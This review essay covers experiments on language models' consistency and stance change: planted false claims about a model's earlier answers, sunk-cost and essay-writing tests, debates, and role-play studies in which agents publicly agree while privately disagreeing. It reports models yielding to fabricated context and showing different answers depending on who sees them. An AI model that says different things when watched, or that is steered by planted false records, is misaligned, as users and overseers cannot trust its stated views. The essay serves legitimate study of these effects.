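In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models about values instead of facts, using 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a scarce hospital bed. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second), and Wang and Koch recorded how likely each model was to give each number. They then presented the dilemma again with a line that falsely attributed to the model a position it had not favoured, such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3". Other versions attributed the same number to the user or to another AI assistant.

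The model counted as having adopted the planted position if that position became more probable than the model's original favourite. The table shows how often that happened. The last column shows how often, in those cases, the planted position survived an argument for the original favourite.

| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI | Survived a counter-argument |
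|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 47% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 27% |

In every model, an answer credited to the model itself worked more often than one credited to another AI. Answers credited to the user usually fell in between. The effect of authorship was 74 points in GPT-4o and 5 points in GPT-5.4.

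Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, and note that it would fit with developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy. Their grouping is loose, since they count Phi-4 as older in their first study and as newer here. They also acknowledge that the newer models are more capable, so either age or capability could explain the difference.

A mild instruction still moved the newer models, and did so much more than a false record of their own past answer. In a separate comparison, Wang and Koch replaced the line about a previous answer with an instruction to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position in 85 per cent of trials with the instruction, compared with 12 per cent with the line about its previous answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 54 and 19 per cent. Perhaps these models took the instruction as a request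 for position 3.

Wang and Koch varied "Note that" and "your" separately, using 20 of the dilemmas and four of the models, to find out which words mattered. Across the four models, adding or removing "your" clearly changed how often they adopted the planted answer, while removing "Note that" alone did not. This pooled result comes mainly from Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-4o. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the planted answer in 36 per cent of trials with "your" alone and in 10 per cent with neither phrase. GPT-4o adopted it often only with both phrases, in 81 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent with "your" alone and 11 per cent with neither. The wording hardly affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

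In the last stage of the experiment, the planted position survived a counter-argument in 26 to 47 per cent of cases in seven of the models, and in 86 per cent in Qwen-2.5. Wang and Koch conclude that a model defends such a position simply because it committed to it a round earlier. The design can't show this, because the counter-argument came in a separate request that omitted what the model had written in the previous round but repeated the false line about its previous answer. The test also included only cases in which that line had already worked. To show that the earlier commitment itself had an effect, they would have needed to send the same counter-argument without the line. The survival rates are better read as a measure of how often the false line holds up against an opposing argument, which it usually did not.

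Falsely telling a model that it gave a different answer earlier can also make it more likely to abandon the answer it has just given. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, asked seven models 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which they had instructed the same model to write in a separate session. They either presented the argument anonymously or told the model that it had produced the argument itself when asked the same question earlier. On average, the models abandoned 48.7 per cent of their correct answers in the anonymous version and 55.7 per cent when told the argument was their own. The share rose for all seven models, by 7 points for GPT-5.1 but only 1 point for Gemma-4-26B. In the second version, the models had two conflicting answers of their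 own to be consistent with, and attributing the argument to them made the wrong answer more persuasive.

### Near and distant views

In another of their studies, Wang and Koch kept the model's real previous answer in the prompt and added a one- or two-sentence argument for a position on the other side of the scale. They varied how far that position was from the model's own. Models generally moved readily toward nearby positions and much less toward distant ones. GPT-4o's average answer moved 31 per cent of the way toward positions one or two steps away, and 7 per cent of the way toward those four or more steps away. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46 and 12 per cent. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3.2, which moved further toward distant positions, and Qwen-2.5, which moved about equally toward both.

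Wang and Koch had a model rate the arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, because distant positions might have had worse arguments. Adjusting for those ratings changed the effect of distance by less than a fifth. The pattern did not appear on 17 factual questions in three of the four models they tested, so it may be specific to questions of value, although the sample is small.

All eight models moved at least slightly toward even their opponents' distant positions on average, and they became less confident in their original answers. None dug in, in the sense of moving away from its opponent. A critic who demands a complete reversal may therefore weaken a model's position without reversing it. This study doesn't show how much the model's previous answer contributed to its resistance, because every prompt with an argument also included that answer.

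Like Gemma, the models in both studies answered without an audience or an assigned persona. Only Wang and Koch's third study had the model discuss the dilemma in a group with three other agents.

### When is it rational to stick to an answer?

An earlier answer can be legitimate evidence. Whether it is depends on what went into it that the model no longer has.

Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and it has answered b. If it considers the question afresh, with errors independent of the first attempt's, and arrives at b again, its confidence should go up. Both attempts would be right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and both wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the chance that b is correct is 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.90. But if the second attempt uses the same knowledge in the same way, agreement adds no evidence, so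 confidence should stay at 0.75.

Gemma's situation was much closer to the second case. It had the same question and the same stored knowledge both times, and its first reply was a single letter, with no reasoning to lose. When Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer and gave no advice, Gemma's final confidence matched its initial confidence almost exactly. Showing the answer instead made it overconfident by 0.21, so they are right to call the effect a bias.

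A bot in a public thread could be in a different position, because its first post may follow a web search or a long calculation, and the program that builds its context may later send back only the post. The post is then the only record of that work, so a model that gave it no weight would be ignoring evidence. The model should still concede when a critic points out an error in the calculation, and it shouldn't become more certain each time it reads its own conclusion.

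There can also be good reasons to keep acting on a position, or at least not to abandon it casually, that don't make it more likely to be correct. A moderation bot that has removed one user's post under a rule should apply the rule the same way to the next user, even if the first decision was a close call. People who relied on an answer are owed an explanation if it changes.

Moral dilemmas are harder to judge, because there is no measure of accuracy to compare confidence with. A model asked for its own best judgment has some reason to give its past answer more weight than another AI's, since its past answer is evidence of what it values, so the ordering that Wang and Koch found is not irrational in itself. The size of the effect in GPT-4o is harder to defend. GPT-4o was usually confident in its original answers, so a report that it had previously answered differently should have been surprising,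 and perhaps open to doubt. Instead, in nine cases out of ten, the planted answer became more probable than the one GPT-4o had actually favoured.

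## Tests of sunk-cost escalation and self-justification in models

When researchers hide or plant a model's earlier answer, that answer is usually only a letter or a number. Researchers have also tested models with versions of the escalation and induced-compliance experiments, which give the model more to justify, such as a failing investment or an essay it has written.

### Investing alone

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's investment task for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials across four studies.

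In the first study, with 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive at a company with falling profits. In half of the trials, it chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research. It then learned that five years had passed and that the chosen division had done well or badly, and it split another $20 million between the two divisions. In the other half, it played a newcomer who inherited a predecessor's choice. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that received the original investment.

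| Who made the original choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65m | $14.41m |
| A predecessor | $5.18m | $14.19m |

Unlike Staw's participants, the model invested slightly less in a failing division when it was responsible for the original choice. The difference is too large to be chance, but responsibility may not be the cause, because the conditions also differed in other ways. When the model had made the original choice, the prompt included a warning that senior management was watching closely and that the model's job depended on sound judgment. The model had also picked its own division, while the newcomer's division was chosen at random.

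In the second study, also with 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. When the division was failing and the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it, the model supported this in none of 500 trials. The other results are ambiguous because Barkett and colleagues use "support" both for agreeing with the vice-president and for favouring the original division. After a good outcome, support was 5.6 per cent when the vice-president proposed reinvesting and 85.8 per cent when the vice-president proposed switching. If support means agreement, o4-mini usually advised abandoning a successful division, contrary to how it had invested in the first study. If it means favouring the original division, the model mostly opposed both proposals.

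### Deciding with a peer

In each of the third study's 500 trials, two agents responsible for a failing investment exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. In 249 trials, one agent was a vice-president with the final say and the other could only advise, and these pairs escalated 46.2 per cent of the time. In the other 251, the agents were peers who decided jointly, and they escalated 99.2 per cent of the time.

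A model that cuts its losses on its own could still escalate when it decides with another agent. Unlike a vice-president who can decide alone, the two agents have to agree. Each message enters both agents' contexts, so if one proposes reinvesting, the other reads a reasoned case for it, and agreeing is the easiest way to reach a joint decision. The first agent may then treat that agreement as independent confirmation, although two copies of a model are likely to share the same errors.

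Barkett and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their study had no condition in which a lone agent got the same number of extra rounds to think, two different models were paired, or a scripted peer argued for the other division. Longer deliberation, pressure to agree, shared errors and the wording of the roles could each have produced the result.

The 99.2 per cent figure may also be wrong. Barkett and colleagues write that about 68 escalations would be expected in each condition if hierarchy made no difference, but their counts of 115 and 249 give about 182. Sixty-eight is the expected number of trials without escalation, so the labels may have been swapped somewhere. They also report that the share of money going to consumer products averaged 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall, which is impossible with groups of nearly equal size. In their discussion,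 they count this study among those in which the model decided rationally. If the counts themselves were swapped, the peers almost never escalated.

### Playing a loyal executive

In the fourth study, o4-mini made a single decision in each of 2,000 trials. The system prompt cast it as a vice-president who had championed one division for more than twenty years, but that division was now declining while its rival grew. The character had stock options tied to the declining division, an insecure job, a reputation at risk, a divorce under way and a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the declining division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget, and it gave that division at least 60 per cent in 97 per cent of trials.

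Barkett and colleagues conclude that pressure and identity can override the model's usual good sense. But they didn't test a version of the prompt without the pressures, so they could compare the result only with an even split. The model also hadn't made any earlier decision in the conversation, because the twenty years of loyalty came from the prompt. The stock options gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division that was separate from any sunk cost. They also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, and a model that simply played this executive convincingly would produce the same numbers.

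Even a short role description can hide the effect an experiment is meant to test. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had a scripted colleague ask a model for a burdensome favour, sometimes after doing the model a favour first. The model complied every time when the prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent-minded. Whether the colleague had helped first made no difference in either case, so the test measured only the effect of the role description.

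Bose also tested for sunk-cost effects in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found none. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the rate of continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of scenario, persona and whether the prompt named the experiment, compared with Bose's benchmark of about 35 points for people. However, the scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the right choice easy.

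### Agents that inherit a dead end

A bot in a thread has its actual earlier searches and posts in its context, not a summary of its past investments. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a record of fruitless work keeps an agent on the wrong path. The agents had to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before the agents started, Xiao and Yu gave some of them a history of ten search steps along a trail that led nowhere, and gave the others ten steps of about the same length through irrelevant documents. Each agent could then make 12 more tool calls, and Xiao and Yu recorded whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

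The dead end made switching less likely in eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 per cent of trials after the irrelevant history and 23.5 per cent after the dead end. The drop was much smaller in the other seven models, ranging from 3.6 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Luna to 17.4 in GLM-5, with Claude Opus 5 at 15. There was no effect in MiniMax M2.5.

Xiao and Yu also presented the same fruitless steps as notes, credited either to the agent itself or to a previous assistant. They detected no difference between the two versions in any of ten models. The estimate for Qwen3-Next was in the opposite direction from escalation, with 8 points less switching when the work was credited to a previous assistant. An earlier benchmark, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), tested for escalation of commitment with a similar contrast, attributing a past decision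 either to the model or to another actor. By that standard, Xiao and Yu's agents showed no escalation, even though the fruitless work made them less likely to switch.

This differs from Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas, where crediting an answer to the model made it more persuasive, possibly because a bare number on a scale gives the model little information except whose answer it was, whereas a search trail contains names and leads to follow up. The instructions may also have contributed, since the user told the agent after the filled-in searches to continue "from where you left off", which an agent could take as a request to stay on the trail.

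If public threads work like these searches, a bot's old posts could keep it arguing the same position by supplying material for its next reply, regardless of who is labelled as their author. Relabelling the posts would then do little to change the bot's position, and the operator would have to remove them or add better material.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

The best-known test of self-justification in a model is *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025), which is based on the induced-compliance procedure. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then asked it four questions about Putin's leadership and record. The figures here are from their January preprint.

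In the first study, with 150 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin were about one standard deviation above the control group's after a favourable essay and about one below after a critical essay. Lehr and colleagues call these effects large by the standards of human experiments, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the spread within each group) of 2.16 for the favourable essays and 1.80 for the critical ones. But the spread here is between repeated runs of one model, which probably differ far less than people do. The same shift in opinion would give a smaller d in a more varied group, so comparing these values with those from human experiments is not informative.

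The second study, with 900 conversations, added the illusion of choice. Half of the prompts told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful because the researchers already had more of the other. The rest told it what to write. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
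|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Choice increased the shift relative to the matching control group from 0.95 to 1.24 after a favourable essay and from 0.81 to 1.09 after a critical one. The shift without choice was therefore about three quarters as large as the shift with choice.

Lehr and colleagues tried to rule out carry-over from the essay. They told GPT-4o that the questions belonged to an unrelated task and that it should answer from its broad knowledge, not from what it had just written. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity, in case having a choice had made the writing more persuasive. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. Their main argument is that carry-over should be the same whether or not the model chose to write the essay, so the extra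 shift when it did choose points to something that works like a self.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the choice instruction is also text and is still in the context when the model rates Putin, so it could affect the ratings directly. A better test would pair the same finished essay with each instruction.

It is also unclear how closely the result resembles human behaviour. Choice made no detectable difference to the students in the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, so GPT-4o behaved more like the textbook account of dissonance than like them. Its training data probably includes many such accounts. Bose's results show that a model can reproduce a known finding when the prompt names the experiment. In an unlabelled version of Asch's line test, gpt-oss-120B never followed a wrong majority, but it did so in 83 per cent of trials when the test was named. Lehr and colleagues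 didn't name their experiment, but they note that their choice instruction is typical of dissonance experiments, and GPT-4o may have reproduced the result associated with it.

### The dispute over authorship

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first Putin study three times, using the chat interface, then the developer interface, and finally a single block of text that labelled each part as the model's or the user's. In each version, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. Ratings moved toward the essay's position every time, including when the user had supplied all the text. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the effect reflects general sensitivity to context and requires no dissonance.

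In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as human. They say they described mimicry of human dissonance and explicitly denied that it indicated sentience. They also say new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

Cummins and colleagues show that a model need not have written an essay to be influenced by it, so the first study no longer counts as evidence of self-justification. They did not repeat the second study, so the effect of apparent choice still needs an explanation. They also go too far in saying that models do not meaningfully distinguish their own text from the user's. Finding an effect under both kinds of authorship doesn't show that the effects are equally large, and Wang and Koch did find such a distinction, as did Kumaran and colleagues.

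The evidence from newer models is about reading persuasive messages rather than writing essays. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 often changed its stated beliefs after reading such messages, with a shift rate of 72.7 per cent when the messages relied on relevant facts. This shows that text in the context can still change the stated beliefs of newer models. It doesn't test whether the effect is larger when the model writes the text itself or chooses to write it.

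### Building the theories into a simulation

Psychologists have found dissonance and self-perception hard to separate because they predict the same behaviour in most experiments. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, approached the problem by writing each theory as a procedure. They used Concordia, a program in which a language model plays characters and another component, the game master, narrates what happens to them. All the characters ran on Google's Gemma 2, but each followed different steps before acting:

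- The Festinger character lists its attitudes and beliefs and checks them against its behaviour. If it finds an important contradiction, it adopts a thought that resolves it.
- The Aronson character, named after the psychologist Elliot Aronson, does the same, but reacts only to contradictions that threaten its view of itself as moral or competent.
- The Bem character looks for no contradiction. It asks what kind of person it is, what kind of situation this is, and what a person like that would do here.
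- A minimal character has none of these steps.

One of the three experiments was Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task from 1959. After turning pegs for half an hour, the character agrees to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable, for either a small or a large payment ($1 or $20 in the original experiment). In the control condition, it agrees only to describe how it found the task. Dissonance theory predicts that the small payment will change attitudes more because it does less to justify the lie. The table shows ratings of the task from −5 to +5, with 50 simulations in each condition.

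| | $5 | $200 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger character | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson character | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem character | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Minimal character | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

All three theories reproduced the effect of the small payment, so this effect can't be used to tell which is right. The minimal character did not reproduce it. Matyas and colleagues say that this character showed no attitude change in any condition, but it rated the task about 0.8 points higher when it had agreed to praise it than in the control condition. Its rating moved toward what it had agreed to say, whether or not the payment was a good excuse for saying it. GPT-4o's shift when it had no choice looks similar.

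Self-affirmation is a better way to tell the theories apart. People write about something they value before the experiment, which usually reduces the attitude change that follows. Writing about any value worked for the Aronson character, because it made the character's view of itself less open to threat. For the Festinger and Bem characters, the value had to be relevant to the task, such as helpfulness before doing someone a favour. An affirmation on an unrelated subject therefore distinguishes Aronson's theory from the other two. Researchers could tell Festinger's theory from Bem's by looking for a recorded contradiction, since only the Festinger character searches for one. This works in a simulation because the researchers wrote the steps themselves, but an ordinary model keeps no such record and could make one up afterwards if asked.

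Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations until the theories gave the expected results. Early characters treated the peg-turning as meditation, so the researchers edited the characters' memories to say that it was tedious. Characters rating consumer goods objected to surveillance and capitalism, and some of those told to eat a worm raised concerns about research ethics. The Festinger character's instructions also say that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it. The results show that each theory can produce the effect when someone spells it out, and Matyas and colleagues claim no more than that. The results are not evidence that an unmodified model works in any of these ways.

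### How close this comes to a public argument

Few of these experiments involve anything like an audience. In Barkett and colleagues' first study, the warning that managers were watching went along with slightly less escalation, but it was combined with responsibility for the original choice. Those managers also wanted good financial judgment, whereas a crowd may punish a bot for changing its mind. GPT-4o wrote about Putin in a conversation with one user, who never objected to the essay. In the boring-task simulation, the next participant pushes back a little by mentioning a friend who found the task dull, but no version omits that remark for comparison.

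The essay experiments are the better guide to stance. They suggest that a bot that has argued for a position will tend to rate it more favourably afterwards, even if the operator gave it no choice of position. They provide little evidence that the bot would defend the position more strongly when attacked.

The loyal executive is the closest match to a bot with a persona, because it has a reputation and an identity to protect, but the system prompt supplied both. An operator who gave a bot a similar biography might get stubborn replies from the first post onward.

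## Experiments that vary the opponent and the audience

A bot in a hostile thread faces both an opponent and an audience. Researchers have varied both by having models debate each other and by changing who can read a model's answer or how many other agents disagree with it. The opponents in these experiments are mostly polite, and the audience is usually one to nine other agents.

### Betting on a debate

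In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged formal debates among ten models available in early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The motions were policy questions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market, and the researchers assigned each model a side. The two models in each debate wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal that had to quote the opponent's claims, and then a closing speech. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and wrote its reasons. In most versions, the opponent could not see the bet.

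A debate has one winner, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100, and well-calibrated bets average 50 in every round, however good the speeches are. Prasad and Nguyen could therefore detect overconfidence without knowing who had won. This mattered because their panel of AI judges was unreliable. It reached a unanimous verdict in only 38 per cent of the debates between different models, and it gave the opposition the win in 72 per cent.

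| Debate | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Copies of one model, private bets | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, private bets | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Copies of one model, bets shown to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 10.7 |

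Bets were too high before the models had read any opposing argument, except when the prompt stated the odds. Bets then rose in every version. In the debates between different models, both sides ended with bets above 75 in 61.7 per cent of cases, but the change in bets varied a lot by model. Gemma 3 27B's average bet rose by 20.8 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 1.4.

This is escalation under opposition, since the models became more confident as they read the other side's case, and they could not all have been right to do so. The cause is less clear. The models were told to include a section in the rebuttal on why their side was prevailing, and to explain in the closing speech why any lost points did not undermine their case. Each model therefore made its later bets just after writing an argument that it was winning. The students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees also moved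 toward what they had written, and self-persuasion would explain both results.

Two variations fit this explanation. When the prompt told models to think through how the opponent could win as well as how they could, the average bet rose by only 3.1 points. When the prompt described the opponent, another copy of the same model, as a highly skilled debater, the bet rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. The description of an opponent can affect how much a model's confidence rises, even when the opponent is no better.

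Prasad and Nguyen did not run a version without the model's own earlier speeches, or one in which a copy of the model that had written nothing read the transcript and placed a bet. The rise in bets could therefore come from the model's own words, the opponent's words, the instructions, or any combination of these. The bets also measure how likely the model thinks it is to win, which is different from its stance. Because the sides were assigned, a model could bet 90 on winning with a position it would reject if asked for its own view. It also had no option to concede.

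### Showing the bets to the opponent

The last row of the table comes closest to a test of the publicity effect. The average bet rose by 10.7 points when copies of a model could see each other's bets, and by 11.1 when the bets were private. The final averages differed by about one point. With 120 bets in each version and a standard deviation of about 15, the margin of error on that difference is roughly four points either way, so a large publicity effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

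However, only a number represented the public. The opponent read the speeches in every version, so the models always stated their case to someone. The opponent was also a copy of the model with no power over it, rather than a crowd that might mock it for backing down.

Prasad and Nguyen also describe the public version inconsistently. In their main text, they say that models were told only that they faced an equal, but the prompt in their appendix also states that each had exactly a 50 per cent chance. If the appendix is right, the fair comparison is with the third row of the table, and showing the bets would have raised the opening average from 50.0 to 63.5 and the climb from 7.1 to 10.7, a substantial publicity effect. The main text is more likely to be right, because the public opening average is nearly identical to the private one without the extra sentence, and o3-mini, which bet exactly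 50 on all twelve of its openings when told the odds, averaged 72 in the public version. Still, the finding of no publicity effect depends on the main text being correct.

### On and off the record

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, varied whether the other participant would see an agent's stance. Two copies of a model take turns for five rounds, playing people whose roles pull them toward opposite sides of a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript now or wait. At each turn, the researchers ask the agent for a public answer and, separately, for an off-the-record one that they say the other participant will never see. Both answers start with one of two labels, such as "endorse" or "do not endorse", and draw on the same conversation history, which contains only public statements.

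When the prompt described only the roles and the decision, the two labels differed in 2.8 per cent of the targeted agent's turns. This rose to 39.9 per cent when the researchers added a past or future connection, such as an upcoming grant application, that gave this agent something to lose by disagreeing openly. When the added background instead gave the agent social reasons to stick to its role, the labels differed in only 0.5 per cent of turns, so extra detail in the prompt was not enough to cause the increase.

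The next table gives the share of turns in which the targeted agent's answer matched its counterpart's public position when disagreement threatened a future benefit.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed off the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.3% | 21.3% |
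| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% |

Being in public made most of the models more accommodating rather than more stubborn. Four models sided with their counterpart in more than three quarters of their public turns but mostly kept their own position in private. In the promotion scenario, one agent explained privately that it had gone along with the committee to "honor my sponsor's influence" but still found the evidence for promotion insufficient. DeepSeek V3.2 instead agreed more often in private than in public. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.7 did the same, by smaller margins, when the pressure came from past events.

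Publicity and social cost had an effect mainly when combined. Without a described social cost, publicity changed almost nothing, which matches its small effects in the debates and in people. The social cost also affected the confidential answers, where agreement had been close to zero before the researchers introduced it.

The experiment could hardly have detected hardening. Even without the added pressure, the targeted agent kept its own position in nearly every turn, both in public and off the record, and a two-valued label cannot show whether an agent holds the same position more firmly. To test whether visibility makes models dig in, researchers would need an agent that starts out undecided or a finer scale, such as Armstrong's log-odds.

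The off-the-record answers are also evidence about self-commitment, because the agent's earlier public statements were in its context each time. By the later rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro had usually agreed with its counterpart several times in public, yet it still disagreed in confidence in more than 90% of turns. Its public statements therefore had at most a weak effect on its confidential answers. The researchers did not run a comparison without those statements, so they can't say how large any effect was.

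Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues are right not to treat the off-the-record answer as the model's true belief. The phrase "off the record" invites candour, and when a story about career risk is followed by a confidential question, the obvious continuation is for the character to admit to going along. A model could write that scene without having held anything back. Measurements inside models are a better way to look for unexpressed disagreement.

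The agents were also accommodating someone whose goodwill they needed. A bot usually doesn't depend on the goodwill of strangers who attack it, unless its system prompt creates that dependence, for instance with an instruction to win followers. Accommodation could even look like hardening if the bot is accommodating supporters who want it to stand firm.

### Private answers in a group chat

In a study of factual questions, private answers changed more than public ones. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents chat for 16 rounds about questions such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The researchers instructed up to three of the agents to keep asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate call hidden from the group. Another model labelled what each agent said in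 the chat as endorsing the false answer, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it.

The study covered six models and three sets of questions. Without an adversary, 0.6 per cent of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent. With three adversaries, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6 per cent of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7 per cent of them. For example, when the agents discussed where a painter was born, the correct answer was Amsterdam and the adversaries' answer was Orchies. One agent had already answered Orchies in private, but in the chat it only remarked on how many others remembered Amsterdam and asked what could explain the difference.

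The gap partly reflects the way it was measured. Agents had to answer the private question, but in the chat they could ask a question or change the subject instead. Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9 per cent of their turns, while agents with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3 per cent, so the format doesn't discourage both groups equally from stating their answers. They also acknowledge that their labelling model may have missed implicit endorsements.

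Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found more agreement in public than in private. Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative and informational influence may explain why the role-play and group chat results differ. In the role-play, disagreeing had consequences and the counterpart supplied a reason to keep quiet, which is normative influence. Nobody in the group chat had anything to lose by disagreeing. The adversaries' repeated claims worked as testimony, which is informational influence, and an agent that treats testimony as evidence changes its answer regardless of who is listening.

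To check whether the private answers only summarised the discussion, Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for their own view rather than the group's conclusion. The share giving the false answer fell from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent. When the researchers hid which earlier messages were the agent's own, the share was 53.9 per cent. As with Xiao and Yu's search agents, the content of the earlier text seems to have mattered more than who it was attributed to.

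Agents that conceded in public were more likely to change their private answer. Among agents that privately gave the true answer before a round, 39.7 per cent of those that endorsed the false claim in the chat privately gave the false answer afterwards, compared with 2.3 per cent of those that corrected it. Some of the endorsers had probably changed their answer before they spoke. Agents that spoke first in a round had heard nothing new since the previous private question, and among them the difference was smaller but still large, at 27.8 against 1.8 per cent.

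This result is consistent with Deutsch and Gerard's suspicion that yielding once makes it easier to yield again. But it is a correlation, as Huang and colleagues say, and an agent already close to switching is more likely to endorse the claim. An experimenter could test for causation by writing either a correction or an endorsement into the agent's turn and then asking the private question.

Other ordinary agents spread the false answer as well. An agent's chance of adopting it in a given round was 9 per cent when none of the other ordinary agents had, and 66 per cent when at least five had. Knowing more facts did not protect agents from adopting it. HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85 per cent of one set of questions correctly beforehand. With three adversaries in the chat, HY3 ended up giving the false answer to 25 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B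 to 80 per cent.

These results suggest that a bot's posts don't reliably show whether critics have changed its answer. A bot that responds to critics with questions and hedges looks unmoved, but it may give the critics' answer when asked directly.

### Hints about what the group thinks

Other people's reactions can sway a model even when they contain no argument. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 workplace decisions, in areas such as content moderation and hiring, each with a correct answer that follows from the stated facts. Four copies of a model first decided alone, then decided again after reading comments that hinted at a wrong answer without stating a vote. Accuracy fell in every model, from 78.7 to 66.0 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.0 to 29.2 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

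The comments' slant caused most of the drop in the better models' scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 77.6 per cent alone, 75.2 per cent with neutral comments and 61.2 per cent with slanted ones. Explicit recommendations from peers lowered its score slightly less, to 65.5 per cent. When the researchers asked this model what the other agents had privately decided, it was wrong 77 per cent of the time, because it wrongly inferred from the slanted comments that the agents agreed.

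Accuracy mostly recovered when agents saw the answers that the others had given alone. Sheshanarayana and colleagues take this as consistent with a mistaken view of the group having caused the errors. But those earlier answers were mostly correct, so an agent that followed the majority would recover too. By their description, the prompt with the hints did not include the agent's own earlier decision. The experiment therefore measures how an audience affects an agent with no earlier decision to defend, and the wrong answers show agents giving in to a group that made no arguments.

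### One ally against a majority

Hostile threads are rarely unanimous, and a single supporter may change how a model responds. In the third study of *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch had a model judge one of their moral dilemmas on the seven-point scale. The model then read arguments from three peers, which were copies of itself with assigned positions, and gave a final judgment. The number of peers that agreed with its initial judgment varied from three to none. They measured the change in the probability of the model's initial answer. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

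| Model | Three allies | One ally, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

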